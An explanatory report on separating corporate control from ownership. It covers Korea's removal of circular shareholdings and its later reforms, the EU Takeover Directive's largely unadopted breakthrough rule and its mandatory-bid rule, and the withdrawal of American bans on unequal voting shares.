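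The number of loops can fall much faster than ownership changes. Suppose company A owns shares in ten affiliates, each of those owns shares in ten others, all hundred of these own shares in Z, and Z owns shares in A. This makes 100 loops, which all disappear if Z sells its shares in A. The groups could therefore have gone from 282 loops to 11 by selling far fewer than 271 stakes.

By September 2018, 22 large groups, about a third of the total, had adopted a holding-company structure. Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that 45 of 92 had one in September 2025. Hyundai Motor, one of the largest groups, kept its circular shareholdings. It proposed a restructuring in 2018 but withdrew it after the hedge fund Elliott and several firms that advise shareholders on voting opposed it.

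### Easier to see, but no narrower

Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculated families' votes and ownership in more than 200 listed group companies a year from 2011 to 2018. As the loops disappeared, the share of these companies that families controlled stayed at about 57%. The average wedge also changed little. It is 9 points in both 2011 and 2018 in the paper's text, but 11 points in 2011 and 10 in 2018 in its table of annual figures. In the table, families had 33% of the votes in both years, and their share of profits rose from 22% to 23%.

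The average wedge was low, but wedges varied widely between companies. The typical company had a wedge of about zero, often because the family's holdings were too small to count as control. In the study's main tests of share values, the average wedge was 22 points for the half of the companies with larger wedges and minus 3 for the other half. A wedge can be negative because the family receives profits through companies whose votes the method does not assign to it.

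Supporters of the reform can reply that transparency was a goal in itself. The Fair Trade Commission objected that loops gave controllers too much power and made the groups harder to understand. An investor can calculate a family's share of the profits in a pyramid chain by chain, but in a group with loops must solve equations for all the companies at once. Korean hedge-fund managers told Chattopadhyay and colleagues that loops made it hard to judge who controlled a company and lowered its share price.

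The study tested whether transparency affected share values by looking at companies that had never been in a loop. If another part of their group became easier to understand, investors could judge these companies better too. Companies that left loops were less suitable for the test because the mergers and share exchanges might have moved value between them.

Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after a group removed its ownership loops. The effect came from companies several steps away from the family and from those in which the family owned little directly. Investors had probably been least certain about the family's incentives in these companies, and they seem to have trusted the companies' reported profits more after the loops were removed.

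The effect on company value depended on the wedge. The study measured value with Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of a company's shares and debts with the book value of its assets. Removing loops had no clear effect on the harder-to-understand companies as a whole. Among these companies, those with small wedges rose in value by about 5% for an average amount of loop removal, while those with large wedges fell by roughly half as much. The evidence for the fall was weak in the main tests and somewhat stronger with a measure that left out stakes in affiliates. Kim (2023) summarizes the findings similarly in *Comments on Governance Transparency and Firm Value*.

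These results come from the August 2023 version, which leaves companies that had been in loops out of its main tests. An earlier abstract by Chattopadhyay and colleagues focused instead on companies removed from loops and reported that they lost value, especially where the family's interests differed most from those of other shareholders.

The valuation results are plausible, but they rest on a small number of restructurings. In an average year only 2% of a group's companies left loops, and in most cases none did. The tests that found a rise in value used 177 to 235 annual observations. The study found no change in deals between affiliates, in profitability or in the families' control. Investors seem to have become better at telling which companies had a serious conflict of interest, but the conflicts did not shrink. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not estimate whether the reform raised the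 total value of Korean companies.

Transparency could still help minority shareholders over time, because investors who can see a large gap between the family's control and its ownership may pay less for the shares, making it more expensive for the family to raise money. But Korean shares were cheap while the loops were disappearing. In the first half of 2018, shares worldwide sold for nearly twice as much per dollar of profit as Korean shares did, according to Jones, who blames this partly on weak corporate governance.

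### The largest groups kept growing

The capital that the largest families directed grew quickly. Korea's nominal GDP rose by about 170% between 2001 and 2017. Hamdani and colleagues report that Samsung's assets rose by 570% and Hyundai Motor's by more than 600% over the same period. Relative to GDP, both groups became about two and a half times as large.

The ten largest groups had 2.2 times the assets of the next 20 in 2008 and 3.7 times in 2018. Seven of the ten largest groups in 2001 were still among the ten largest in both 2008 and 2018. According to Jones, large groups' share of all sales in Korea had fallen slightly since 2011 but was still 32%.

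Samsung Electronics became one of the world's most successful companies, and its sales abroad would have made the group larger under almost any ownership rules, so this growth does not show that the rules backfired. But a family can remove every shareholding loop and still direct more capital each year, because the ban does not limit a group's size or the number of industries it may enter.

Hamdani and colleagues suggest that Korea's reforms had limited effects because they concentrated on corporate governance and political support did not last. After the 1997 crisis, Korea required large companies to fill half their board seats with independent directors, made it easier for shareholders to sue, and restricted affiliates' guarantees of one another's debts. Group companies' debts fell from about 80% of their assets in the mid-1990s to 50% in the early 2000s, but independent companies' debts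 fell as well. Conservative presidents were generally reluctant to confront the groups, and some liberal ones lost interest.

### The revised Fair Trade Act and the figures for 2026

A revised Fair Trade Act took effect at the end of December 2021. It raised the minimum stakes for new holding companies back to 30% of listed subsidiaries and 50% of unlisted ones, but let existing holding companies keep their smaller stakes. It also restricted votes on shares in circular holdings that a group already owned when it first became large enough for the ban to apply. Groups already subject to the ban, such as Hyundai Motor, kept their votes.

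The Act did more to widen the rules against private gain, which forbid group companies from giving unfair benefits to companies in which the controlling family has a large stake. These rules now cover any group company in which the family owns at least 20%, and any company more than half owned by such a company. The number of companies covered rose from 265 to 835 in 2022, according to Kim Hyun-dong (2026) of the news site iNews24. By 2026 it was 1,047, nearly a third of all companies in groups with a controlling person. The rules may make it harder for a family to exploit a wedge between its control and its ownership, but they do not require the family to narrow it.

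In September 2026 the Fair Trade Commission published ownership figures for 89 groups with a controlling person. Seo (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper Financial News that the number of loops had fallen from 1,435 to 233 in a year. Nearly all the change came from one group, the food producer Sajo, which cut its loops from 1,426 to 220. Sajo entered the count only in 2025, when it grew large enough for the disclosure rules to apply. Those rules covered 102 groups in 2026, but only 47 faced the stricter limits on shareholding between affiliates, according to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026).

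The number of loops outside Sajo rose from nine to 13, even though Taekwang and KG removed their last loops and Hyundai Motor stayed at four. The increase probably came from groups new to the count. Such groups also caused the rise in two-way shareholdings from nine to 14.

The gap is still very wide by the Commission's measure. Families directly owned an average of 3.5% of their groups' shares in 2026, while families, affiliates and other insiders together held 61.4%. Both figures were slightly lower than in 2025, when families owned 3.7%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership*. The gap had widened in the ten largest groups between 1999 and 2018, as affiliates' holdings rose from 46.6% to 55.2% and the controllers' direct stakes fell from 1.8% to 0.8%.

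These official figures overstate the wedge because they leave out what a family owns indirectly. If a family owns all of a holding company that owns all of a subsidiary, the family's direct stake in the subsidiary is zero and the insiders' share is 100%, even though the family receives all the profits and there are no minority shareholders. Affiliates' holdings can even rise while the wedge shrinks, if a parent buys out the other owners of its subsidiaries.

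Some families have also gained shares as pay. In 2025, fifteen groups made 585 agreements to grant shares to controllers, relatives or executives, up from 353 in 2024. Nineteen of the 2025 agreements were with controllers or relatives who held executive posts. Such grants raise a family's cash-flow rights at the other shareholders' expense.

### Loops through foreign companies

Groups can place some of their holdings abroad, where the restrictions are weaker. In 2026, 115 foreign affiliates of 34 groups owned shares, directly or indirectly, in 88 Korean affiliates. Lotte had the most of these foreign affiliates, with 22. The Commission found 32 cases in 2025 in which holding companies had invested in Korean affiliates through foreign ones. Asia Business Daily describes this as a way around the rules on holding companies.

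A fight over Korea Zinc, a large metal refiner, tested how far a group could take this. Its affiliate Young Poong owned about a quarter of its shares and had joined the private equity firm MBK Partners to try to take control. In January 2025, the day before a shareholders' meeting, an Australian subsidiary of Korea Zinc bought just over 10% of Young Poong. The two companies then owned shares in each other, with Korea Zinc's stake held through the subsidiary.

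Korea Zinc's managers wanted this loop because of a rule in the Commercial Act, Korea's main company law. If a company and its subsidiaries together own more than 10% of a corporate shareholder, that shareholder cannot vote its shares in the company. The rule discourages managers from using affiliates to protect themselves, but Korea Zinc's managers used it to stop an opponent from voting. With a quarter of the votes blocked, a side with 34% of the shares would cast 45% of the remaining votes.

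In March a Seoul court rejected the move because the Australian subsidiary was not the type of company the rule covered. Korea Zinc transferred the shares to another Australian subsidiary that did qualify, and Young Poong could not vote at the annual meeting later that month. Young Poong and MBK complained to the Fair Trade Commission that the loop evaded the ban on circular shareholding. Korea Zinc replied that the ban covered only Korean affiliates. The Commission's 2025 count of 1,435 loops seems to have left this one out, since all of them belong to five other groups.

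The Korea Zinc loop removed votes from a rival, whereas the older loops, such as the Shin family's, added votes to the family's own side. Korea Zinc's managers gained power without anyone on their side acquiring more of its shares, so measuring the wedge there would miss much of the loop's importance.

### Directors' duties and treasury shares

In July 2025 Korea amended the Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. The change matters when groups reorganise through mergers. Suppose a family owns 40% of X and 10% of Y, and each company is worth $100 million. If they merge on terms that value X at $120 million and Y at $80 million, the family's combined stake rises from $50 million to $56 million. Y's other shareholders lose $18 million, and X's other shareholders gain $12 million.

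Neither company has lost any assets, so directors who owed a duty only to their company could argue they had done nothing wrong. Y's minority shareholders now have a stronger case against those directors. The amendment may make it harder to use a merger to transfer value to the family, but the family can keep its votes.

Korea has since required companies to cancel treasury shares, and in April 2026 the government was consulting on the detailed rules, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Treasury shares averaged only 1.9% in groups with a controlling person in 2026, but the SK group's holding company had 24.6% and Lotte's had 23.6%.

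Cancelling these shares does not change the wedge immediately, because they carry neither votes nor dividends. A family with 25% of all the shares in a company like SK already casts 33% of the votes and receives 33% of the dividends. But cancellation prevents the company from selling its treasury shares to a friendly investor during a takeover fight. Such a sale would give the family and the investor almost half the votes between them.

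The news agency Newspim (2026) reported in July that the Fair Trade Commission also plans to leave out treasury shares when it calculates a family's stake for the rules on private gain. If a company holds a fifth of its own shares, a family with an 18% stake would then count as owning 22.5%, above the 20% threshold.

Another part of the plan would narrow the gap between control and ownership more directly, by raising the minimum stake a holding company must own in a newly listed subsidiary from 30% to 50%, the minimum for unlisted ones. A holding company with $1 million could then control only $2 million of equity in such a subsidiary, compared with $3.3 million under the present rule.

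## Why did the EU's breakthrough rule have so little effect?

The European Union's breakthrough rule suspends unequal voting rights and limits on share transfers when someone bids for a company, so that a buyer of most of the shares can take control even if the founder has most of the votes. Unlike the laws in the United States, Japan, Israel and Korea, it does not try to change who owns shares in which company. The rule became law in 2004, but member states could decline to apply it, and nearly all did. Even a compulsory version would probably have exposed only a few percent of listed companies to such takeovers, because a controller could escape it by owning just over a quarter of the capital or by using a pyramid.

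### What Article 11 suspends

A takeover bid is a public offer to buy a company's shares from its shareholders. The EU's Takeover Directive (*Directive 2004/25/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2004) governs bids for companies listed on the EU's regulated markets. Article 11 is the breakthrough rule, which has two stages.

The first stage starts when the bid becomes public. Shareholders have between two and ten weeks to accept, and during that time limits on share transfers cannot stop them selling to the bidder. This applies to limits in the company's charter and in contracts, although contracts between shareholders are covered only if they date from after the Directive's adoption. If the board wants to fight the bid, for instance by issuing new shares to a friendly investor, Article 9 requires it to ask a shareholders' meeting first. At that meeting, a share that normally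 carries ten votes carries only one, and any cap on how many votes one shareholder can cast does not apply.

The second stage applies only if the bidder holds at least 75% of the voting capital after the bid. The bidder can then call a shareholders' meeting at two weeks' notice to replace the directors or change the charter. Voting caps and special charter rights to appoint directors lapse, and multiple-vote shares again carry one vote each at that first meeting. The founder's extra votes return at the next meeting unless the bidder uses the first one to abolish the high-vote shares.

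Shareholders who lose rights in this way are entitled to "equitable compensation". The Directive leaves the method to each member state, but the bidder must state in its offer document how much it will pay and how it calculated the amount.

The rule does not apply to several kinds of shares, rights and companies. Voting restrictions remain on shares that carry a financial advantage in return, such as a higher dividend. Governments keep special rights over companies if those rights are compatible with the EU treaties, and cooperatives are exempt. The Directive also defines multiple-vote shares as a separate class, which excludes French "loyalty" shares. These belong to the ordinary class and gain a second vote once the same person has held them for two years.

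Non-voting shares do not count towards the 75%. A founder who owns all the voting shares is safe from the rule even if those shares make up only a tenth of the capital, because a bidder who buys the other nine-tenths has bought no voting capital.

### Three bids

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 with ten votes each, and the public owns 80 with one vote each. She has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71.4%, but only 20% of the shares, so the wedge is 51.4 percentage points. Without the breakthrough rule, a bidder who bought all the public shares would own 80% of the company but have only 28.6% of the votes. With the rule, each share carries one vote at the first meeting after the bid, so the bidder wins by 80 votes to 20 and can remove both the board and the founder's extra votes.

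That bid is hard to win. The bidder needs 75 shares and can buy only from the public, so it must buy 94% of the public's 80 shares. Roth, Hopt and Opalski (2024) point out in *Basic Issues Surrounding the TOD's Transposition* that index-tracking funds cannot sell into a bid during the offer period. If such funds own six of the 80 shares, the bidder can buy at most 74, and the founder keeps control.

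If the founder instead owns 26 ten-vote shares and the public owns 74 ordinary ones, she has 77.8% of the votes, and no bidder can reach 75% of the capital without her. The first stage would still remove her extra votes at a meeting about defences against the bid, but she can stop the bid by refusing to sell.

The founder with 20% could get the same protection by buying six ordinary shares for $24 million. Her control rights would rise to 73.6% and her wedge would fall from 51.4 points to 47.6. Coates (2003), in *Ownership, Takeovers and EU Law*, expected large shareholders to respond to a compulsory rule this way and assumed they would have several years' notice.

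In the third case, a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of the target. The family has 26% of the target's cash-flow rights, so its wedge is 25 points. A bidder can buy at most 49% of the target, and Article 11 has nothing to suspend because every share has one vote. A second holding company with another 51% stake would cut the family's cash-flow rights to 13.3% without weakening its control. The Directive's only measure against pyramids is a requirement in Article 10 that companies disclose significant shareholdings held through them.

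### How the rule became optional

The breakthrough rule grew out of a dispute over another proposed rule, which would have barred boards from obstructing a takeover bid without shareholders' approval. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had been trying since 1989 to pass a takeover directive containing that rule. German companies and politicians turned against it after the British company Vodafone took over Mannesmann, a large German company, in 2000. They objected that German boards would have to stand aside while companies elsewhere kept other protections. On 4 July 2001 the draft failed in the European Parliament on a tied vote of 273 to 273.

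The Commission then asked seven company-law experts for advice. Clarke and Skog, who both attended the negotiations, describe what followed in *The Genesis of the Takeover Directive* (2024). In January 2002 the experts proposed that control in a takeover should follow economic risk. A bidder who had bought a large enough share of the capital that bears the company's losses would get a matching share of the votes. Each member state would set the threshold, up to 75%.

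If a state had set the threshold at half, a founder would have needed half the capital to be safe. The final text fixed it at 75%, the highest the experts had allowed, and counted only capital with votes, so a founder with 26% of that capital was safe.

Even the experts' version of the rule did not cover pyramids. The experts distinguished "technical" barriers to a takeover, such as shares with ten votes each, from "structural" ones that arise from who owns ordinary shares. Davies and Pietrancosta (2024), in *The Defensive Measures Provisions of the Takeover Directive*, add that the EU hardly had the political legitimacy to break up control that matched a controller's economic stake. That explains why the experts exempted a direct 51% holding, but it is a weaker reason for exempting a family that holds 51% of the votes through a pyramid while receiving only 13.3% of the profits.

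The Commission's proposal of October 2002 covered voting caps but left out multiple-vote shares. The Commission reported that virtually all member states had opposed a rule covering both. Sweden, Finland and Denmark, where many listed companies had two classes of shares, argued that nobody had shown that such shares prevented takeovers. The Commission accepted this argument and agreed that removing votes could cause constitutional problems in some countries.

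Sweden had a lot to lose from the rule. The Wallenberg family controlled both Investor and Electrolux with small stakes, and around 1990 outsiders owned enough of the capital in each company for a bidder to pass the rule's 75% threshold without the family's shares.

Leaving out multiple-vote shares satisfied the Nordic countries, but Germany, Britain, Austria and the Netherlands wanted the rule to cover those shares. In March 2003 Greece, which was chairing the negotiations, put them back in. Its definition of multiple-vote shares left out French loyalty shares, and France dropped its opposition. The Nordic countries, which had supported the narrower version in principle, now fought the rule.

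In May 2003, Portugal proposed letting states and companies choose whether to apply the rule. Greece, which then chaired the Council, declined to put this forward because it thought the change would defeat the purpose of the law. Italy chaired next and presented a simpler version in November, which governments approved within a week. Several of them reportedly traded their support for help on unrelated laws, in Britain's case one on the rights of temporary workers. The Commission said it could not support the text, but Parliament passed it in December by 321 votes to 219.

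The result was Article 12, which lets a member state exempt its companies from Article 9 on board defences, Article 11 on breakthrough, or both. A state that does this must still let a company adopt the rules voluntarily, by the same shareholder vote needed to change its charter, and reverse that decision later.

The third option is reciprocity. Suppose company X applies the breakthrough rule and receives a bid from company Y, which has kept its founder's ten-vote shares. X's home state may allow X to suspend the rule against Y if X's shareholders authorised this no more than 18 months before the bid. Some supporters hoped that reciprocity would encourage countries to adopt the rules so that their companies could buy others abroad more easily. Davies and Pietrancosta found no evidence that it did.

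Adoption was voluntary, and the companies the rule would have affected most were unlikely to choose it. A founder with 20% of the capital and 71.4% of the votes can block adoption at the shareholder meeting, because Article 11 suspends her extra votes only once someone has made a bid. A company without a controller could adopt the rule more easily, but it would usually have no extra votes to suspend.

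### Who adopted it

The European Commission's *Application of Directive 2004/25/EC on takeover bids* (2012) found that three of the 27 member states, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, had adopted the breakthrough rule, while 19 had adopted the rule on board defences. The Commission had expected shareholders to press companies to adopt the optional rules where states had not, but it concluded that this "appears not to have been the case".

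The Commission decided against making either rule compulsory. Investors, companies and others who answered its survey said there were already enough ways to get past takeover defences, and the Commission saw too little economic evidence for a change. That evidence was bound to be thin, because the financial crisis began soon after the Directive's May 2006 deadline, there were few bids to study, and the breakthrough rule applied only in three countries with very small stock markets.

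Later accounts put the number of adopters even lower. Roth and colleagues name only Estonia, but they rely on a survey of 22 states that did not include Latvia or Lithuania. The survey reported no case of the rule being used in Estonia. Davies and Pietrancosta say that no state seems to have adopted the rule entirely and call it a "complete failure". By any of these counts, no country where large companies have unequal votes adopted the rule.

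A few states adopted parts of the rule that deal with voting caps, which limit how many votes a large shareholder can cast. Spain lifts the caps once a bidder reaches 70%, and France suspends them at the first meeting after a successful bid. Because a company can use caps to protect managers who own almost no shares, lifting them makes control easier to buy, but it doesn't reduce the voting power of a founder whose shares carry ten votes each.

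Articles 11 and 12 were still unchanged in the official text of January 2024, and policy has since moved further from them. A 2024 EU directive requires states to allow multiple-vote shares for companies joining certain markets. In February 2026 the Commission began a review of shareholder law, but according to *From SRD II to SRD III*, a briefing from the European research institute ECGI, the review concerns the separate Shareholder Rights Directive.

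Loyalty shares, which the rule never covered, have since spread. France made double votes for long-term holders the default for listed companies in 2014. Davies and Pietrancosta report that the proportion of large French listed companies with double votes rose from 58.5% in 2007 to 73.5% in 2020. In Italy, 73 listed companies, about a third of the total, had loyalty votes at the end of 2023, while only six had two classes of shares. Even if every member state adopted Article 11, it would not cover most of the extra votes in these two countries.

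### How many companies a compulsory rule would have reached

The best estimate comes from *The impact of a Break-Through rule on European firms*, in which Bennedsen and Nielsen examined 1,035 European companies with dual-class shares. With a threshold of 75%, the controller would have directly lost control in 3% to 5% of them and would probably have lost it in another 11% to 17%. The companies at risk were most often in Germany, Italy and Scandinavia.

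Coates compared an earlier version of these figures with all 5,162 listed companies in the EU data. About 50, or 1%, would have become open to a takeover, and another 150 or so might have. Most dual-class companies would have been unaffected, either because the controller already owned more than a quarter of the capital or because her shares of the votes and the capital were so close that the extra votes added little to her defence. A fifth of all listed companies belonged to pyramids, which the rule would not have affected.

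These counts give a small family firm the same weight as a multinational, and unequal votes were common among the biggest companies. Burkart and Lee cite a survey in which more than a third of the 300 largest European companies departed from one share, one vote in 2005. The companies at risk may therefore have accounted for more than 4% of the market's value, though none of these figures shows how much more.

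A count of companies at risk on the first day also leaves out a slower effect of the rule, which is to limit how many new shares a company can issue. Suppose a founder owns 30 ten-vote shares out of 100, and the rest carry one vote each. Without the rule, the company can issue up to 230 new one-vote shares and she will still hold half the votes, with only 9.1% of the capital. With the rule, it has to issue fewer than 20, because at 20 her stake falls to 25% of the capital and a bidder could in principle buy the rest. Bennedsen and Nielsen also estimate how far the rule would have limited share issues.

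So a compulsory rule would have worked mostly as a minimum ownership requirement. To be certain of keeping control through ten-vote shares, founders would have had to own just over 25% of the capital, compared with 9.1% in an American company with the same shares. This would have limited the gap between control and ownership in new and growing companies, even if no bidder ever used the rule. Controllers' incentives worsen fastest when their stakes are very small, so the rule might have prevented some of the worst cases.

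### Would it have been a good rule?

Supporters wanted control to be contestable, meaning that someone who could run a company better should be able to buy it. In the earlier example, the controller owns a tenth of a company that is worth $95 million to all its shareholders and another $5 million to her alone, and she turns away a buyer who could make it worth $140 million.

Only the controller's veto was blocking the sale, and the breakthrough rule lets the buyer bypass it by going to the other shareholders. Suppose the buyer offers $120 million for the whole company. The other shareholders accept, because they receive $108 million for shares that were worth $85.5 million to them. The controller can sell her tenth for $12 million. If she also gets $5 million as compensation for her lost benefits, she has $17 million instead of the $14.5 million she had before. The buyer has then paid $125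 million for something worth $140 million to it, so everyone is better off.

The example depends on the buyer being better. The Commission's review notes that some buyers mainly want to control a larger business, and that shareholders may sell under pressure or with poor information. The rule would open a company to those buyers too. It also works only if someone can calculate the controller's loss. If a court awarded her only the market price of her shares, she would be $2.5 million worse off than before. But if it awarded her everything she could have extracted by refusing, the bidder would save nothing by using the rule.

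Some opponents objected that the rule infringed property rights. People who held high-vote shares had often paid for them or accepted a smaller stake because of them, and the Nordic governments said that the threat of losing the votes would make such shares hard to value and companies harder to finance. Ireland worried that the rule would breach its constitution, though EU lawyers later reassured it on the wider point. The objection is much stronger for existing shares than for new ones, whose buyers would know about the rule. Exempting existing share classes would have met most of the objection, but it would also have protected the very companies that the rule was meant to open to takeovers.

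Coates was sceptical for a different reason. He thought the rule was not clearly better than the status quo, and that any version should have expiry dates and exemptions because the EU would find a mistake hard to correct. He preferred to open control to challenge periodically rather than continuously, so that a founder might have, say, ten years to carry out a plan before a bidder could break through.

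The objection most relevant to the gap between control and ownership is that the rule could have pushed controllers into pyramids. Under the rule, a founder with ten-vote shares would have needed just over 25% of the capital to be safe from a takeover, while a chain of three 51% stakes gives the same safety with 13.3%. A European pyramid also would not have faced the American tax on dividends between companies. A controller with 15% of a company would therefore have had a good reason to replace ten-vote shares with a pyramid, which shareholders would have found harder to understand.

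Nobody knows how many founders would have built pyramids in response to the rule, because it never applied anywhere with enough dual-class companies to test the prediction. Building a pyramid means setting up holding companies and finding investors for each of them, and investors often pay less for shares in a holding company. For a founder who already held close to 25% of the capital, buying a few more percent would usually have been simpler.

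### The mandatory bid as a check on pyramids

Article 5 of the same Directive is compulsory. It requires anyone who acquires control of a listed company to offer to buy all the other shares. Some scholars credit a rule of this kind with keeping pyramids out of Britain. The offer must at least match the highest price the buyer paid for the same kind of share over a period of six to twelve months before the bid. Each state decides what percentage of the votes counts as control. In the survey of 22 states, 12 chose 30% and seven chose a third or 33%. Poland, one of those seven, moved to 50% in 2022.

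A mandatory bid rule can raise the cost of building a pyramid. Suppose a group wants to control a company worth $100 million. Without the rule, it could buy 35% for $35 million and leave the rest with the public. If the rule applies at 30%, the group must be ready to buy all the shares for $100 million. If every shareholder accepts, the company becomes a wholly owned subsidiary, with no minority shareholders and no gap between control and ownership at that level.

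A group can stay below the 30% threshold by holding 29%, but this leaves it vulnerable to a rival's offer for the other 71%. The group cannot defend itself by buying a few more shares, because passing 30% would oblige it to bid for the whole company. This is why Kandel and colleagues think the British rule made pyramids unstable.

The argument holds where rivals are willing to bid and existing stakes are small enough for them to overcome, as in Britain. By the end of 2022, the three largest shareholders together held half the shares in fewer than 20% of British listed companies. In seven EU states, including Italy, Belgium and Poland, a single shareholder held at least half the shares in 40% or more of listed companies, and a rival cannot win control from a majority shareholder who refuses to sell.

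Article 5 also applies only when someone acquires control. A family that has always owned a business can put it into a subsidiary, sell 49% of the subsidiary to the public and keep 51%, without having to bid for the rest. It can then repeat this one level down. The rule makes it expensive to build a pyramid by buying companies, as the American utility groups did in the 1920s, but adds no cost for a family that builds one by selling shares in companies it already owns.

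The evidence from the rest of Europe fits these limits. Of the 22 states in the survey, 19 already had a mandatory-bid rule before the Directive, and the others introduced one because of it. Yet the survey found pyramid structures in 18.1% of listed companies in those states. Pyramids might have been more common without the rule, but it did not get rid of them. The survey also describes pyramids as a weak defence against takeovers, which is true of a chain that includes a 25% stake but not of one with 51% stakes throughout.

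Pyramids became less common in Italy in the years before 2006. Davies and Pietrancosta link the decline to better capital markets, which gave companies other ways to raise money. They also cite research that found groups of large shareholders, bound by voting agreements, taking the pyramids' place. Three shareholders with 18% each who agree to vote together are as hard to dislodge as one with 54%.

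The mandatory bid can even protect a controller by reducing the number of possible buyers. Someone who would pay $35 million for her 35% may not have the $100 million needed to buy everyone out. If she wants a high price for giving up her private benefits, the buyer must offer that price to all holders of the same kind of share. Buying the top of a pyramid can be more expensive still, because it may count as acquiring control of the listed companies below and require a bid for each. Some states waive the rule for such indirect purchases, which makes the pyramid cheaper to buy but leaves the lower companies' minority shareholders without an offer.

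British investors may deserve some of the credit given to the 30% rule for the scarcity of pyramids. Britain has long let companies set up many kinds of defence before a bid arrives, yet few do. The usual explanation, Davies and Pietrancosta report, is that pension funds, insurers and other large investors have been reluctant to hold shares in companies with such defences. These investors also helped shape the British takeover code, so both the rule and the scarcity of pyramids may reflect their influence. Adopting the 30% threshold would not give another country such investors.

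## Why were bans on unequal voting shares withdrawn?

The breakthrough rule would have allowed unequal voting shares until someone bid for the company. Older rules banned such shares or kept companies that had them off the stock exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) refused to list these companies for about 60 years, and German law banned new multiple-vote shares for 25 years. Both bans were withdrawn mainly because companies could go where the rules were looser. Israel's ban, introduced in 1990, nearly closed the gap between votes and ownership at the companies it affected, but the same people kept control.

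### The New York Stock Exchange turns against non-voting stock

By 1900 nearly all American companies gave each share one vote, although state laws let them choose otherwise. Over the next two decades more and more of them sold non-voting common stock to the public and kept the voting stock for insiders. William Ripley, a Harvard professor of political economy, called this the "crowning infamy" among the devices that took power from investors.

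The NYSE's decision to list the car maker Dodge Brothers in 1925 caused an outcry. Bainbridge (1991), in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*, recounts that Dodge sold the public $130 million of bonds, preferred shares and non-voting common shares, while an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it $2.25 million, less than 2% of the total. In January 1926 the exchange announced that it would consider voting control when companies applied to list. By 1940 it had a flat rule against non-voting common stock. It also effectively refused to list companies with two classes of common stock carrying different votes, though it made an exception for Ford in 1956.

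The 1926 announcement had little immediate effect. At least 288 companies issued non-voting or limited-voting shares between 1927 and 1932, almost as many as between 1919 and 1926. The Depression then eliminated most of these structures, and they stayed rare long after the economy recovered. One survey found only 30 companies with such shares on American markets between 1940 and 1978, and never more than 11 in a single year.

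Bainbridge thinks the NYSE's refusal was almost certainly the main reason. Investors could trade NYSE shares more easily than others, which probably made it cheaper for listed companies to raise money, and a listing also brought prestige. Few companies would give up these benefits for extra votes.

### The exchange retreats

The other American markets were less strict. The American Stock Exchange accepted two classes of voting stock if one carried no more than ten times as many votes per share as the other and holders of the class with fewer votes could elect at least a quarter of the board. Nasdaq, an electronic market run by an association of securities dealers, had no rule on voting rights. During the 1980s Nasdaq became a serious alternative to the NYSE, and one study found that moving to the NYSE no longer measurably raised a company's share price.

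Hostile takeovers gave managers a new reason to want extra votes. Of 44 listed companies that adopted unequal voting shares between 1962 and 1984, 37 did so after January 1980. Another 34 adopted them between March 1986 and May 1987.

Many companies introduced unequal voting shares by a method that cost their managers nothing. Suppose managers own 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the company gives every shareholder one new ten-vote share for each share held. Everyone's percentage of the votes stays the same at first, but holders must convert the new shares into one-vote shares before selling them. Once all the outside investors have converted theirs, the managers have 220 of the remaining 380 votes, or 57.9%. They still own 20% of the company, so their share of the votes exceeds their ownership by 37.9 percentage points, though they haven't bought any shares.

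In 1984 General Motors announced that it would issue shares with half a vote each to help pay for Electronic Data Systems. The NYSE chose not to enforce its rule against General Motors and declared a moratorium while a committee studied the question. It sent a survey to more than 3,200 companies, investors and others. Only 13% replied, and most of those favoured allowing two classes of shares if shareholders approved.

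In 1986, the NYSE asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule. Its proposal would let a listed company adopt unequal votes with the approval of a majority of its independent directors and a majority of the votes held by public shareholders. In *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986), the exchange said it still believed in the old policy, but that competition "may very well preclude the Exchange from unilaterally retaining" it. The SEC's chairman gave the same explanation at hearings on the proposal that December, noting that no other American market required one vote per share (SEC 1986).

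### Rule 19c-4 and the court

If competition between markets was the problem, one remedy was a single rule for all of them. The SEC first tried to get the three markets to agree on one, but the talks collapsed, reportedly because the American Stock Exchange resisted. In July 1988 the SEC imposed its own rule, Rule 19c-4.

The rule barred the exchanges and Nasdaq from listing a company that took away or reduced the votes of its existing common shareholders. This ruled out distributing ten-vote shares, capping the votes of large holders, and giving extra votes to people who had held their shares for several years. But the rule did not require one vote per share. A company could still go public with unequal votes, and a listed company could sell new shares with fewer votes than the old ones. The SEC also exempted foreign companies and structures that American companies had adopted before July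 7, 1988.

The SEC applied the rule even when shareholders had approved the change, because it thought they could be led into approving something that hurt them. Suppose managers own 10 of 100 shares, and the company offers to swap any share for one with ten votes and a lower dividend. A small investor's choice won't decide who controls the company, so she keeps the higher dividend. If every outside investor does the same, only the managers swap, and their 10 shares carry a majority of the votes. In an ordinary shareholder vote, reading a long, technical document is rarely worth a small investor's time, and managers can pressure large institutions that want the company's business.

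Bainbridge, who had helped lobby the SEC over the rule as a lawyer in private practice, found this reasoning weak because shareholders face the same difficulties in every vote, and the law usually lets the majority decide anyway. Bainbridge thought the better objection was that managers who propose such a plan have a conflict of interest, since they are supposed to protect shareholders but stand to gain control without paying for it. That objection doesn't apply to a company going public, because investors who dislike the shares can refuse to buy them or pay less.

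The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit and won in June 1990. The SEC had relied mainly on its power to regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes. The judges held that Congress had given it this power chiefly to make sure shareholders were properly informed, and that dividing votes among shareholders was a matter for state law. They wrote in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990) that the SEC's reading would let it use listing rules to create a federal company law covering everything from independent directors to quorums.

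The court expressly took no position on whether the rule was wise. An adviser to institutional investors told the Los Angeles Times, "This is a dark day in corporate governance" (*Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock*, 1990). The SEC did not appeal, and Congress did not intervene.

### The standard that survives

The ruling stopped the SEC from imposing a voting rule, but the exchanges could still adopt one. The NYSE had already adopted a version of Rule 19c-4 in December 1989, and the dealers' association proposed one for Nasdaq soon after the decision. In 1994 the three markets agreed on a uniform policy at the suggestion of SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, according to an SEC notice (2008).

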